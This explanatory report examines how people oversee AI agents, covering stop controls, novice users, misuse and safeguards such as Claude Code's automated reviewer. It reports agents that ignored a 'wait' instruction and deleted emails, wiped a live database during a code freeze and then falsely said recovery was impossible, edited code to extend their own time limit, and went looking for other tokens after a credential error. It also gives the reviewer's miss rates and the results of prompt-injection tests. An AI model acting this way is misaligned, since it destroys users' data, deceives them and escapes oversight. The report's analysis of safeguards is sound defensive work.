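A user who monitors an agent has to find the important information while the agent is still acting. For a task about how flies walk, the team's lead researcher, Ryo, did this quickly by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs as two lines. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls, and if they don't, something has already gone wrong. Passi and Singh want developers to show users a few such signals instead of an exhaustive log.

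A comparable signal for the 48,000 deleted files would have been a running count of deletions, shown next to the roughly 7,300 the developer expected. At the script's average speed, the count would have passed that number within about 16 seconds, with more than 85 seconds of deletions left.

But a good signal covers only some errors. Ryo also described a bug that occurs when data pass between two programming languages, one of which numbers items from zero and the other from one. Every label shifts by one video frame and may now describe the wrong moment of the fly's movement, but the code runs without an error message and the plot still looks plausible.

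Users steer the agent before the run, by setting limits and giving guidance. The biology team debated how much guidance a fair test should include. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. In one small experiment the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one made the run more expensive. Users face a similar choice, because the agent has to guess whatever they leave out, but writing a complete request means doing much of the work they hoped to delegate.

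This fieldwork explains why watching is difficult, but it doesn't measure how well people do it. The team ran its agents under set conditions and examined the results and logs afterwards, rather than observing them continuously. Passi also co-wrote the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which developers did little live monitoring, so the two studies aren't fully independent. Still, the biologists were specialists who were looking for errors and had time to do so. An office manager with other work to do would presumably miss more.

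### Why a stop fails or comes late

The simplest reason an agent isn't stopped in time is that nobody is watching. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes a night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features of an iPhone app in 14.6 hours. One agent managed the others and approved their plans, and two more AI systems reviewed each change, so no step needed a person. The model was working only 26% of the time, so anyone who stayed up to supervise would have spent nearly eleven hours looking at builds, tests and idle time.

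Even someone who is paying attention may not have the stop control on the device they are using. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had begun deleting email from her inbox. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that she had come to trust the agent over weeks of work on a test inbox. She then connected it to her real one and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that she lost more than 200 emails.

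Yue wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. A screenshot in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* shows her telling the agent that it had not stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host".

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, when the program running an agent shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more. Her explanation fits how agents work, though outsiders can't easily confirm it.

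The story comes entirely from Yue's own posts and screenshots. The incident database records only a reported *attempt* to delete emails, so the figure of 200 is less certain than the rest. But the episode embarrassed Yue, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend, so Yue is unlikely to have invented it.

Both of Yue's safeguards depended on the model following her instructions. The instruction to wait was only text in the model's input, and nothing outside the model enforced it. When that text disappeared, Yue went from being in the loop to being on the loop, without warning. Her commands to stop were messages to the same model. Killing the processes worked because it didn't depend on the model's response, but she had to be at the computer to do it. Cutting off the agent's access to the mailbox might also have worked, if the email service allowed that from a phone.

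A time limit can stop an agent when nobody is present, but the agent must not be able to change it. Passi and Singh describe a 2024 test of the AI Scientist, an automated research system from Sakana AI. When its experiments overran their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

Even a successful stop can cause problems if it interrupts a task partway through. Suppose an agent pays 300 supplier invoices and marks them all as paid at the end. If the user stops it after 140 payments, the accounts will show 300 unpaid invoices, and a second run will pay those 140 invoices again. An agent that marked each invoice straight after paying it would be much safer to interrupt. A user who doesn't know when their agent marks invoices as paid may well hesitate to stop it, while the payments continue.

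### When the agent stops to ask

An agent can also pause by itself. In Anthropic's February data, Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it, particularly on complex tasks. These pauses have an advantage over watching because the agent has already stopped, so a slow reply delays the work but does no damage.

Most of the pauses had little to do with danger. In 35% of cases Claude offered a choice between approaches, and in 21% it paused to get diagnostic information or test results. Vague requests accounted for 13% and missing credentials or access for 12%. Only 11% were requests for approval before an action.

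The main weakness of relying on an agent to ask is that it has to recognise when it should, and an agent that is confidently wrong has no doubt to prompt it. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had run into a credential problem, which is a fairly common reason for Claude to pause, but it looked for another token instead.

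The surrounding program can also end a pause before the user has answered. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, describes a feature in version 2.1.198, released on 1 July 2026, that let the agent carry on if the user didn't answer its question within 60 seconds. This can help on an overnight run, where an unanswered question about the colour of a button could waste eight hours. But a user who steps away for a few minutes loses the chance to decide, and if the timer applies to every question, that includes questions about deleting contracts. Alders calls the feature a "misfeature", which seems fair when it applies to consequential questions.

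*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends mechanisms that require agents to pause and request human input, with the degree of intervention matched to the action's risk and reversibility. A pause that the program enforces doesn't depend on the model detecting its own uncertainty. For risky actions, though, such a pause amounts to a permission prompt, and people approve most permission prompts.

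### One person and many agents

Osmani's *The Code Agent Orchestra* contrasts a "conductor", who guides a single agent in real time, with an "orchestrator", who assigns work to several agents and checks on them periodically. The orchestrator gets more done, but each agent works unobserved between checks.

Suppose the office manager has *n* agents running and looks at each in turn for 30 seconds. Each agent then goes unwatched for (*n* − 1) × 30 seconds between looks. If a problem starts at a random moment, the average wait before the manager looks at that agent is (*n* − 1)² × 30 / (2*n*) seconds, counting the wait as zero if the manager is already looking.

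| Agents | Attention per agent in an hour | Time unwatched between looks | Average wait before a look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 minutes | None | None |
| 5 | 12 minutes | 2 minutes | 48 seconds |
| 20 | 3 minutes | 9.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 100 | 36 seconds | 49.5 minutes | 24.5 minutes |
| 1,000 | 3.6 seconds | 8.3 hours | 4.2 hours |

These waits don't include the time the manager needs to understand the problem and stop the agent. They are also optimistic, because they are based on a manager who never takes a break, recognises any problem at a glance and instantly remembers what each agent is supposed to be doing. Even with five agents, the average wait of 48 seconds is longer than the median Claude Code turn. A manager with 20 agents would struggle to answer the agents' questions within 60 seconds.

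The last row describes a real experiment. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led and 999 helped, with no researcher steering them. If one person had watched the whole time without sleeping, they could have given each agent about 103 seconds of attention, which is how long the script took to delete the 48,000 files.

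Humans had little involvement even before the team grew to 1,000 agents. Anthropic's earlier proof of the theorem took dozens of agents 11 days. Martin says that a researcher directed that work, but the Anthropic paper on it describes Claude as running largely autonomously, with people occasionally commenting on priorities or offering encouragement.

Nobody needed to watch the larger team for mathematical mistakes, because a computer can check every step of such a proof. Each agent also worked in its own sandbox without internet access. A classifier (an automated reviewer) checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a second system reviewed the team's actions afterwards. All requests to the model passed through one gateway outside the sandboxes, so shutting that gateway would presumably have halted the whole team at once. The experiment shows that 1,000 agents can do useful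 work under carefully prepared conditions without a human watching each one. Few offices have similar safeguards, so the result doesn't justify letting 20 agents work unsupervised on a company's live server.

Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, estimates that people can keep track of "perhaps fewer than ten" agents and wants to outlaw large swarms. This is an informed guess by a writer on agents, not an experimental result, and any single limit is hard to defend. Ten agents that only search files may be easy to supervise, while one agent that can pay invoices may be too much for a distracted user. Still, the figure is a sensible warning about agents that someone has to watch directly, and by the arithmetic above it may even be too high.

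With alarms, one person can oversee many more agents than by checking each in turn. Suppose each agent sets off an alarm once every 100 hours, and a manager needs five minutes to investigate it. Twenty agents would produce one alarm every five hours, which is easy to handle. A thousand would produce ten an hour and occupy the manager for 50 minutes of every hour, even if no two alarms arrived together. That would leave little time to look for problems the alarms missed. The five-minute estimate also assumes that the manager can tell from the screen whether the agent has made a mistake.

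## What changes when the user need not be an expert?

Someone who can do a job by hand has a fair chance of noticing when an agent does it wrong. Most people who gave computers technical jobs used to have that ability, because they had to write the commands themselves. With an agent, an office manager who has never typed a command can have a server cleaned up, and someone who can't program can have an app built. As a result, honest users can cause accidents they can't foresee, and malicious users can attempt things that once took training or accomplices.

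### One command, two readers

Suppose the agent on the office manager's server skips the temporary folder and asks for permission to run this command:

`find /srv/shared -type f -mtime +730 -delete`

| Part | What it does | What an experienced administrator might think |
|---|---|---|
| `find /srv/shared` | Searches the shared folder and every folder inside it | Does that include the legal department? |
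| `-type f` | Considers only files | Fine |
| `-mtime +730` | Picks files that nobody has changed for more than 730 days | A file that people read every day but never edit would count as old |
| `-delete` | Deletes each of them immediately | There's no recycle bin. Is there a backup? |

The administrator would probably refuse at first, because replacing `-delete` with `-print` lists the same files without deleting any, and there is little reason not to check that list first. The manager sees a line that begins with "find", which sounds harmless, and ends with "delete", which is what they asked for. The prompt is accurate and complete, but it gives the manager almost no basis for deciding whether to approve the command.

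The administrator also lacks some of the knowledge needed, because they can't tell from the command that the company must keep signed contracts for ten years. The manager may well know that. Checking this command takes knowledge of both the tool and the business, and the manager could provide the business knowledge if someone showed them a list of the file names. But they would have to know that such a list was possible and ask for it.

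An approval prompt helps only to the extent that the user refuses a larger share of harmful requests than of harmless ones. A user who can't tell the two apart refuses both at the same rate. If they refuse one request in twenty, they stop 5% of the harmful actions and block 5% of the useful ones. To stop half of the harmful actions, they would have to refuse half of all requests, which would make the agent close to useless. So a novice who approves every request may be making a reasonable choice with the information they have.

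Refusing also has worse consequences for a novice. An administrator who rejects the command can do the job another way in a few minutes, but the manager would have to leave the disk full or pay somebody to fix it.

### The Replit deletion

The best-known accident involving a non-specialist happened in July 2025 to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. Lemkin was trying "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and an AI writes it. He used Replit, which advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding". According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Replit promoted its tools with the story of an operations manager "with 0 coding skills" whose software had saved a company $145,000.

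Lemkin knew the software business well, but he was testing whether he could build a commercial app without a developer. He had a prototype within hours, ran up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days, and called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. Then he found that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and false reports.

He ordered a code freeze, meaning nothing should change without his permission. By SaaStr's own account, there were eleven separate warnings in capital letters. During the freeze, the agent ran a database query that returned no results, and it responded with commands that wiped the live data. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

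When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases, that a rollback was impossible in this case and that it had destroyed every version of the data. All of this was wrong. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and on 19 July he posted that it had worked.

He could have caught this mistake without being a programmer. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature and said it reversed database changes. But a user who has just heard from the product that recovery is impossible has little reason to check the manual. An experienced developer would have been more suspicious, because hosting companies often keep copies that their customers can't see, as PocketOS found in 2026.

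The agent had no good basis for its answer either. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said it "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Its confession was also doubtful in places. It told Lemkin it had destroyed "months of work in seconds", although SaaStr had been building the app for nine days. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's account of the damage.

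His lack of expertise had also mattered before the deletion. SaaStr admits that nobody there had considered that the app's test and live versions would share one database. A developer would probably have checked this before loading real records.

Expertise would not have prevented everything, though. The freeze existed only as instructions to the agent, and SaaStr says that Replit offered no way to enforce it. The agent could have ignored the same instructions from a professional, and professional users have since lost live databases too. Lemkin's inexperience seems to have affected how exposed the data were and how close he came to giving up on recovering them.

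Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, but Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted live data, which he called "unacceptable". SFist (2025) reports that he offered a refund and announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones. Replit also gave the agent access to the documentation and worked on a mode in which it could plan without changing anything. Separating the databases is the most useful of these changes for a novice, because it protects users who don't know they need it.

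### First-time users on easy tasks

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) provides better evidence of how novices usually get on with agents than one user's bad week does. The researchers first reviewed 102 products marketed as AI agents, excluding those meant for specialists, and sorted the advertised uses into three groups: operating other software for the user, creating documents such as slides, and finding or analysing information.

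They then watched 31 people try agents for the first time. Most were well educated, and 20 used generative AI daily or almost daily. In an hour-long video session, each person did two of three 20-minute tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. They used OpenAI's Operator or Manus, two general-purpose agents that can control a computer, and described their thoughts as they worked.

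Most participants completed the tasks reasonably well and liked the agents. Average usability scores ran from 69 to 91 out of 100 depending on the task and the agent. But Shome and colleagues also identified five barriers:

- Users didn't know what the agents could do, so writing a prompt felt like a gamble.
- The agents expected trust, including access to accounts, before they had earned it.
- They didn't adapt to how closely each person wanted to be involved.
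- They produced more messages than people could follow.
- They often failed to recognise their own limits and got stuck in loops.

Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error. Many of those using Operator did not notice that anything was wrong, because the agent froze without an error message. Some blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. The interviewer had to step in after participants repeatedly reworded their requests to fix a problem that the wording had not caused.

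Unfamiliar tools made oversight even harder. Several participants asked for slides and were surprised to see the agent writing HTML, the code behind web pages. Another participant was watching the screen and reading the messages, but couldn't tell whether "clicking element" in the log was a fault or jargon, and didn't know whether to intervene.

People did better when they could judge the result from everyday knowledge. One doubted that a rental car would cost $10 a day, and another noticed that Manus had recommended nonexistent courses. The researchers had chosen tasks familiar to ordinary people, so these sessions were probably an easy case. A user who asks for a database can't rely on everyday knowledge of what databases usually cost or look like.

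The study has no comparison group of experts, so it can't show how much of the trouble came from inexperience. A frozen screen with no error message might have puzzled a programmer too. The study also tested products from 2025, and OpenAI has since folded Operator into another product. The finding most likely to last is that a person can be satisfied with an agent while misunderstanding what it is doing.

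### Do experts catch more?

Two studies from 2026, both in programming, compare people with different levels of skill. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew some Python complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automated checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect, which violated a requirement but passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

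| Self-rated skill in Python | Participants | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

Programming skill seems to help, although the groups at either end of the range are tiny. Beginners fixed about two of twelve defects, and advanced programmers fixed about eight of fourteen. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If that holds more widely, novices won't become good overseers just by using agents a lot.

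Participants usually didn't realize when they had missed a silent defect. In 79% of these cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator of success. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Finding a defect may itself take time, so this doesn't prove that slowing down would have helped.

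A visible failure briefly made people more careful. Participants fixed half of the silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing checks, but only one of eleven when a correct task came in between. A novice who has seen a failure may therefore become less careful again after a single success.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied how well students understood their code, rather than how well they spotted errors. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their code directly. The other half had a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, all the students answered questions about the code they had submitted.

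The agent's users finished faster and submitted more accurate code but understood that code much less. Among students with the chatbot, those who had scored better on a background quiz also produced better pages. With the agent, weaker students submitted code about as accurate as that of stronger students, though they still understood less of it.

Finished work used to be decent evidence that its maker understood it. If an agent did the work, a manager who relies on employees to check it can no longer tell from the result which of them could have spotted a mistake. The study used students and an older model, and it didn't test whether the students would have caught dangerous actions, so any conclusion about oversight is inferred from its findings about understanding.

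There is even less evidence on approvals. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers know little about whether developers who understand security risks better also approve an agent's actions more carefully. It also cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, yet were more likely to think their code was secure.

Experts may gain more from choosing what not to delegate than from checking agents' work well. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) draws on observations of 13 developers with at least three years of professional experience and a survey of 99. The developers planned the work, supervised the agents actively and gave them only a few tasks at a time. They didn't always read the code the agents wrote, but they did complex tasks and wrote the core logic of their products themselves.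 A novice can't easily copy this, because recognizing a program's core logic takes experience.

These developers described their habits in 2025, and later surveys suggest that many programmers now watch less closely. Expertise does not guarantee effective oversight. The advanced programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues left about 43% of the silent defects in place, and the experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed sometimes took passing tests as evidence that unfamiliar code was correct. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that experts can lose skill by relying on automation.

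### Compared with what?

The strength of the case against novices using agents depends on what they would have done otherwise. Without an agent, an office manager might have sorted the files by date and deleted the old ones by hand, including contracts, and an agent could easily be safer than that. Balepur and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since students with the agent produced more accurate pages than students who had to write the code themselves.

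But without agents, many people who now use them for technical work would have hired somebody or given up on the idea. To see why this matters, suppose 100 people each want one job done. In this invented example, an expert causes an accident in 1% of jobs, a novice working alone in 10%, and a novice with an agent in 3%.

| Without an agent | People | Expected accidents without an agent | Expected accidents with an agent |
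|---|---|---|---|
| They would do it alone | 20 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| They would hire an expert | 30 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| They would not do it | 50 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 100 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

With agents, the accident rate per job falls from 4.6% to 3%, but twice as many jobs get done, so the total number of accidents rises by about 30%. A company that sells agents could truthfully say that they make each job safer, even though insurers would see more claims.

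The extra jobs have value, so it would be odd to count only the accidents. An operations manager who builds a useful tool has gained something they couldn't have afforded to hire an expert to make. The main concern is the 30 people who swapped an expert for an agent. In this example their risk triples, and they may not notice because the finished work looks much the same.

The table also counts every accident as equally bad. Novices working alone rarely get to the point of running a live database of customer records. If agents let them attempt bigger jobs, the average accident could become more serious even as the number of accidents per job falls.

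### When the user means harm

The users discussed so far have wanted the job done properly, but an agent can also lower the skill that a malicious user needs. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, helps to explain why. It describes systems as more "agentic" the more complex their goals and surroundings are, the more they plan on their own, and the more directly they act.

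One of their examples is cyber offence. A chatbot that advises a human hacker is at the low end. It scores low on direct action because its effect depends entirely on what the human does with the advice. A system that can win a staged hacking contest without help is in the middle, and a system that plans and carries out a real intrusion from a general instruction is at the high end.

Someone who relies on a chatbot has to understand its advice, apply it, notice when it fails and work out what to ask next. Each step takes some skill, and a person without it gets stuck. An agent takes over most of these steps, so the user mainly needs to describe what they want. This is a good reason to expect that agents need less skill from their users than chatbots do.

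Toner and colleagues wrote that more advanced agents "could" let less skilled people conduct cyberattacks, but they didn't measure this effect. Agents at the time were poor. When workshop participants asked one to reserve a specific book at a specific library branch, it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch.

Anthropic published stronger evidence a year later. In August 2025 it described a seller of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) who seemed unable to build the harder parts without Claude's help. In November it reported a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, and that people had stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each campaign.

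The ransomware seller is an example of AI replacing skill. The spies presumably had skilled colleagues, so their campaign is better evidence that AI can replace labour and let a small team attack many targets at once. The 80 to 90% figure may understate the human role. If the handful of human decisions included whom to attack and when to go further, people still controlled the most consequential parts.

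Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported successes that had not happened, so the attackers had to check its claims. The need to check was an obstacle to full autonomy in 2025, but it is weak evidence about attacks now because agents have since become far more reliable at long tasks. Anthropic is also the only source for most of the details, and it can see only the misuse it detects on its own service.

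### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The best experiment on whether AI gives novices dangerous skills found no clear effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks of a kind that could be misused, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The AI companies' safety classifiers, which might have blocked some answers, were switched off.

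Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Before the trial, a panel of subject specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without it, overestimating both how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help them.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Plausible results range from AI users succeeding about a quarter as often as the others to 2.6 times as often.

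Other measures slightly favoured AI. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full group. They also got further through the steps of the tasks. After seeing the data, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. It estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, but the uncertainty range again included no benefit.

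One reason for the weak result is that the models often gave wrong answers about materials. Hong and colleagues also suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise an incorrect reply or to ask a good follow-up question. The same lack of knowledge can make someone a poor overseer of an agent, as in the accidents, and a poor user of dangerous advice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn physical techniques better by watching than by reading.

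The trial's main limitation as evidence about agents is that the AI only gave advice, while the participants did all the laboratory work themselves. This puts the trial at the chatbot end of CSET's comparison. Software agents can't do manual laboratory work, so the need for physical skill should continue to protect against some kinds of misuse unless the laboratory itself is automated. Computer crime has no such barrier, since an agent can carry out the whole task through its tools. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence about mid-2025 models' advice on manual work, but very little evidence about agents that act on computers.

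The results also can't show what later models would do. Hong and colleagues caution against using them as an estimate of the worst case, because models, users' skills and tools for automating laboratory work are all changing. A better model might give fewer wrong answers, which would reduce the need for a novice to spot them, but it would not by itself improve the novice's manual skill.

### Fewer people who can refuse

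Besides supplying skill, specialists act as a check on mistakes and bad intentions, even if nobody hired them for that purpose. If SaaStr had hired a developer to build its app, the developer might have asked on the first day where the test data were stored. An accountant who gets an odd instruction about a payment can ask what it is for.

Suppose a harmful plan needs *k* helpers, and each independently has a probability *q* of refusing or reporting it. The chance that nobody does is (1 − *q*)ᵏ. If *q* is 20%, that chance is about 33% for a plan that needs five helpers, 80% for a plan that needs one, and 100% for a plan that needs none.

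Criminals choose accomplices they expect to cooperate rather than independent strangers, and employees of a state spying agency rarely refuse orders. For such groups *q* may already be close to zero, so replacing people with agents removes little restraint. The change matters most for a person acting alone who could never have recruited anyone, and perhaps for an executive whose staff would have objected.

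The agent may also refuse, because developers train models to turn down harmful requests. A well-trained model might do so more reliably than a frightened or well-paid accomplice. But copies of one model tend to share the same weaknesses, so a misleading request that fools one copy will probably fool the next. A team of five agents therefore offers much less protection than five people who each have to be persuaded. In the spying case Anthropic reported, this kind of refusal failed for most of the operation.

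An honest novice instead needs someone to raise doubts they wouldn't think of. An agent could ask the office manager whether the company has to keep any old files, or tell a user like Lemkin that the test version is connected to live records. It has the technical knowledge the user lacks, and it doesn't get bored. But the user can't tell a well-informed objection from a confident mistake, and the Replit agent sounded just as certain when it wrongly said that the data were gone for good.

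## What can protect people when they are too slow to intervene?

Several safeguards still work when nobody reacts in time. Some limit what an agent can reach or how fast it can act, while others give people more time or make the damage reversible. At PocketOS, an agent fixing a test environment found a forgotten token and used it to delete the live database with a single command. The safeguards would have helped there to very different degrees:

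| Safeguard | What it improves | Effect on the PocketOS deletion | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Reach | A token for web domains only could not have deleted the database | Someone has to set them up and keep them current |
| Sandbox | Reach | A closed network would have stopped the command | The agent can't use outside services |
| Limit on actions or spending | Rate of action | None, because one command did all the damage | Large legitimate jobs stop halfway |
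| Automated reviewer | Intervention time, because the check comes first | Probably a block | Missed dangers and false alarms |
| Enforced delay | Intervention time | Two days to cancel the deletion | Wanted deletions wait too |
| Circuit breaker | Rate of action and intervention time | None, for the same reason as the limit | Work stops until someone responds |
| Separate backup | Reversibility | Recovery within days | Storage, and time to restore |
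| Log | Time to understand the damage | A record of the command | Someone has to read it |

### Limits set before the run

Limits on what an agent can do work at any speed, because nobody has to notice a problem in time. In Claude Code, users can write rules that allow an action, deny it or require a permission prompt for it. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a deny rule applies even when the user has switched off permission prompts. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how engineers at Nuro use such rules to forbid recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it.

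An instruction in the conversation gives weaker protection. If a user writes "don't push", Claude Code's automated reviewer will block matching actions, but it has to find that message again before each decision. The message can disappear when the program shortens a long conversation. Summer Yue said her email agent lost its instruction to wait in this way.

Deny rules also cover only the dangers their writer thought of. An allowlist avoids this problem by blocking every action that nobody approved in advance. Anthropic recommends a Claude Code mode that works this way for locked-down scripts. It suits them because a script needs the same few actions every time, whereas an agent with an open-ended task will keep needing actions that nobody listed.

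Staufer and colleagues note that Claude Code's sandbox isolates both files and the network. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because users must configure each new capability and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. In the PocketOS case, repairing the test environment on a hosting company's servers probably required a connection to that company. The deletion went through the same kind of connection, so blocking it would probably have prevented the repair too. A narrower token would have been better protection because it would have allowed the repair but not the deletion.

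A limit on how much an agent can do caps the damage however long a person takes to respond. If an agent may pay out at most $500 a day, an overnight mistake costs at most $500. This is especially useful for payments, which no backup can restore. The limit has to count effects, such as deleted files, rather than tool calls. A cap of 100 tool calls would not have saved the 48,000 files that Claude Code deleted in September 2026, because a single script deleted them all.

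### How Claude Code's automated reviewer decides

Many of an agent's actions never reach the reviewer. Anthropic's engineering post from March 2026 and its current documentation describe this sequence:

1. Claude Code checks the user's own rules, which can allow the action, deny it or bring up a prompt. Auto mode ignores allow rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
2. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead.
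3. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because users can review them through version control.
4. Everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services, goes to the reviewer. In a quick first stage, the reviewing model answers only whether to block the action, and leans towards yes.
5. If the answer is yes, the model considers the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.
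6. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the refusal.

The reviewer has to judge what an action would really do and whether the user authorised it. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user agrees to it. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting the branches (parallel versions of a program's code) in bulk.

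The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and the results because they might contain an attacker's instructions. The reviewer therefore can't tell where a detail came from. At PocketOS, which used a different coding tool, it would have seen a request about the test environment and a command to delete a volume, but couldn't have checked what was on the volume. It would probably have blocked the command anyway. The March post lists searching for other tokens after a login error among the actions the reviewer should stop, and newer versions also block the deletion of stored data that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name.

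Claude Code's auto mode pauses after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt. Users can't change these thresholds. In some runs, such as those a script starts overnight, nobody is there to answer a prompt. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached a threshold, but now it only refuses the action and the agent keeps working.

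Anthropic launched auto mode in March as a research preview for teams. On 7 August the company announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, unless the user had chosen another default. It also stopped charging those users for the reviewer's computation. By 12 November, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

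### False alarms and misses

Anthropic's March post gives error rates for the first stage alone and for the two stages together:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses in 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses in 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

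The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. This is probably the right tradeoff for most users. With the false-alarm rate down to 0.4%, a run of 250 actions would include one wrong block on average, and the agent can usually find another way to do the task. Without the second stage, the rate would be 8.5%, or about 21 wrong blocks per run, and many users would switch the reviewer off.

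The 17% is based on so few actions that the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

In August, Anthropic reported that the reviewer missed 11% of the planted commands in its study of 1,053 testers, who missed 86%. Anthropic did not give a new false-alarm rate. In adversarial tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. In an evaluation by another firm, Trajectory Labs, attempts to hijack Claude models through planted instructions succeeded in 0% of cases in auto mode and 0.09% with permission checks off. The Claude models therefore seem to have resisted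 nearly all of these attacks by themselves, leaving few for the reviewer to stop. Attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automated reviewer succeeded in 5.83% of cases. Willison (2026), a software developer, welcomed the results but asked for more independent confirmation.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions that its safety systems had flagged is harder to interpret. Unrequested harm rated at least 7 on a scale of 0 to 10, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. Unrequested harm was also more common in manually approved sessions at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

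The comparison could mislead if the safety systems flag one kind of session more often than the other. If they flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, the flagged sessions would include about six manual ones and seven auto-mode ones with serious unrequested harm. Auto mode's apparent advantage disappears once its sessions are about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged, which is possible because they tend to run longer and give the safety systems more to flag. If auto-mode sessions are flagged less often, the real advantage is larger than it looks. Anthropic would need to publish the flagging rates to settle this.

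Independent researchers found far more misses when they made the user's request ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) was the first such test of auto mode. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later gave the same kind of task to three products. In one example, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files, and the agent includes files that belong to somebody else. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's 93%.

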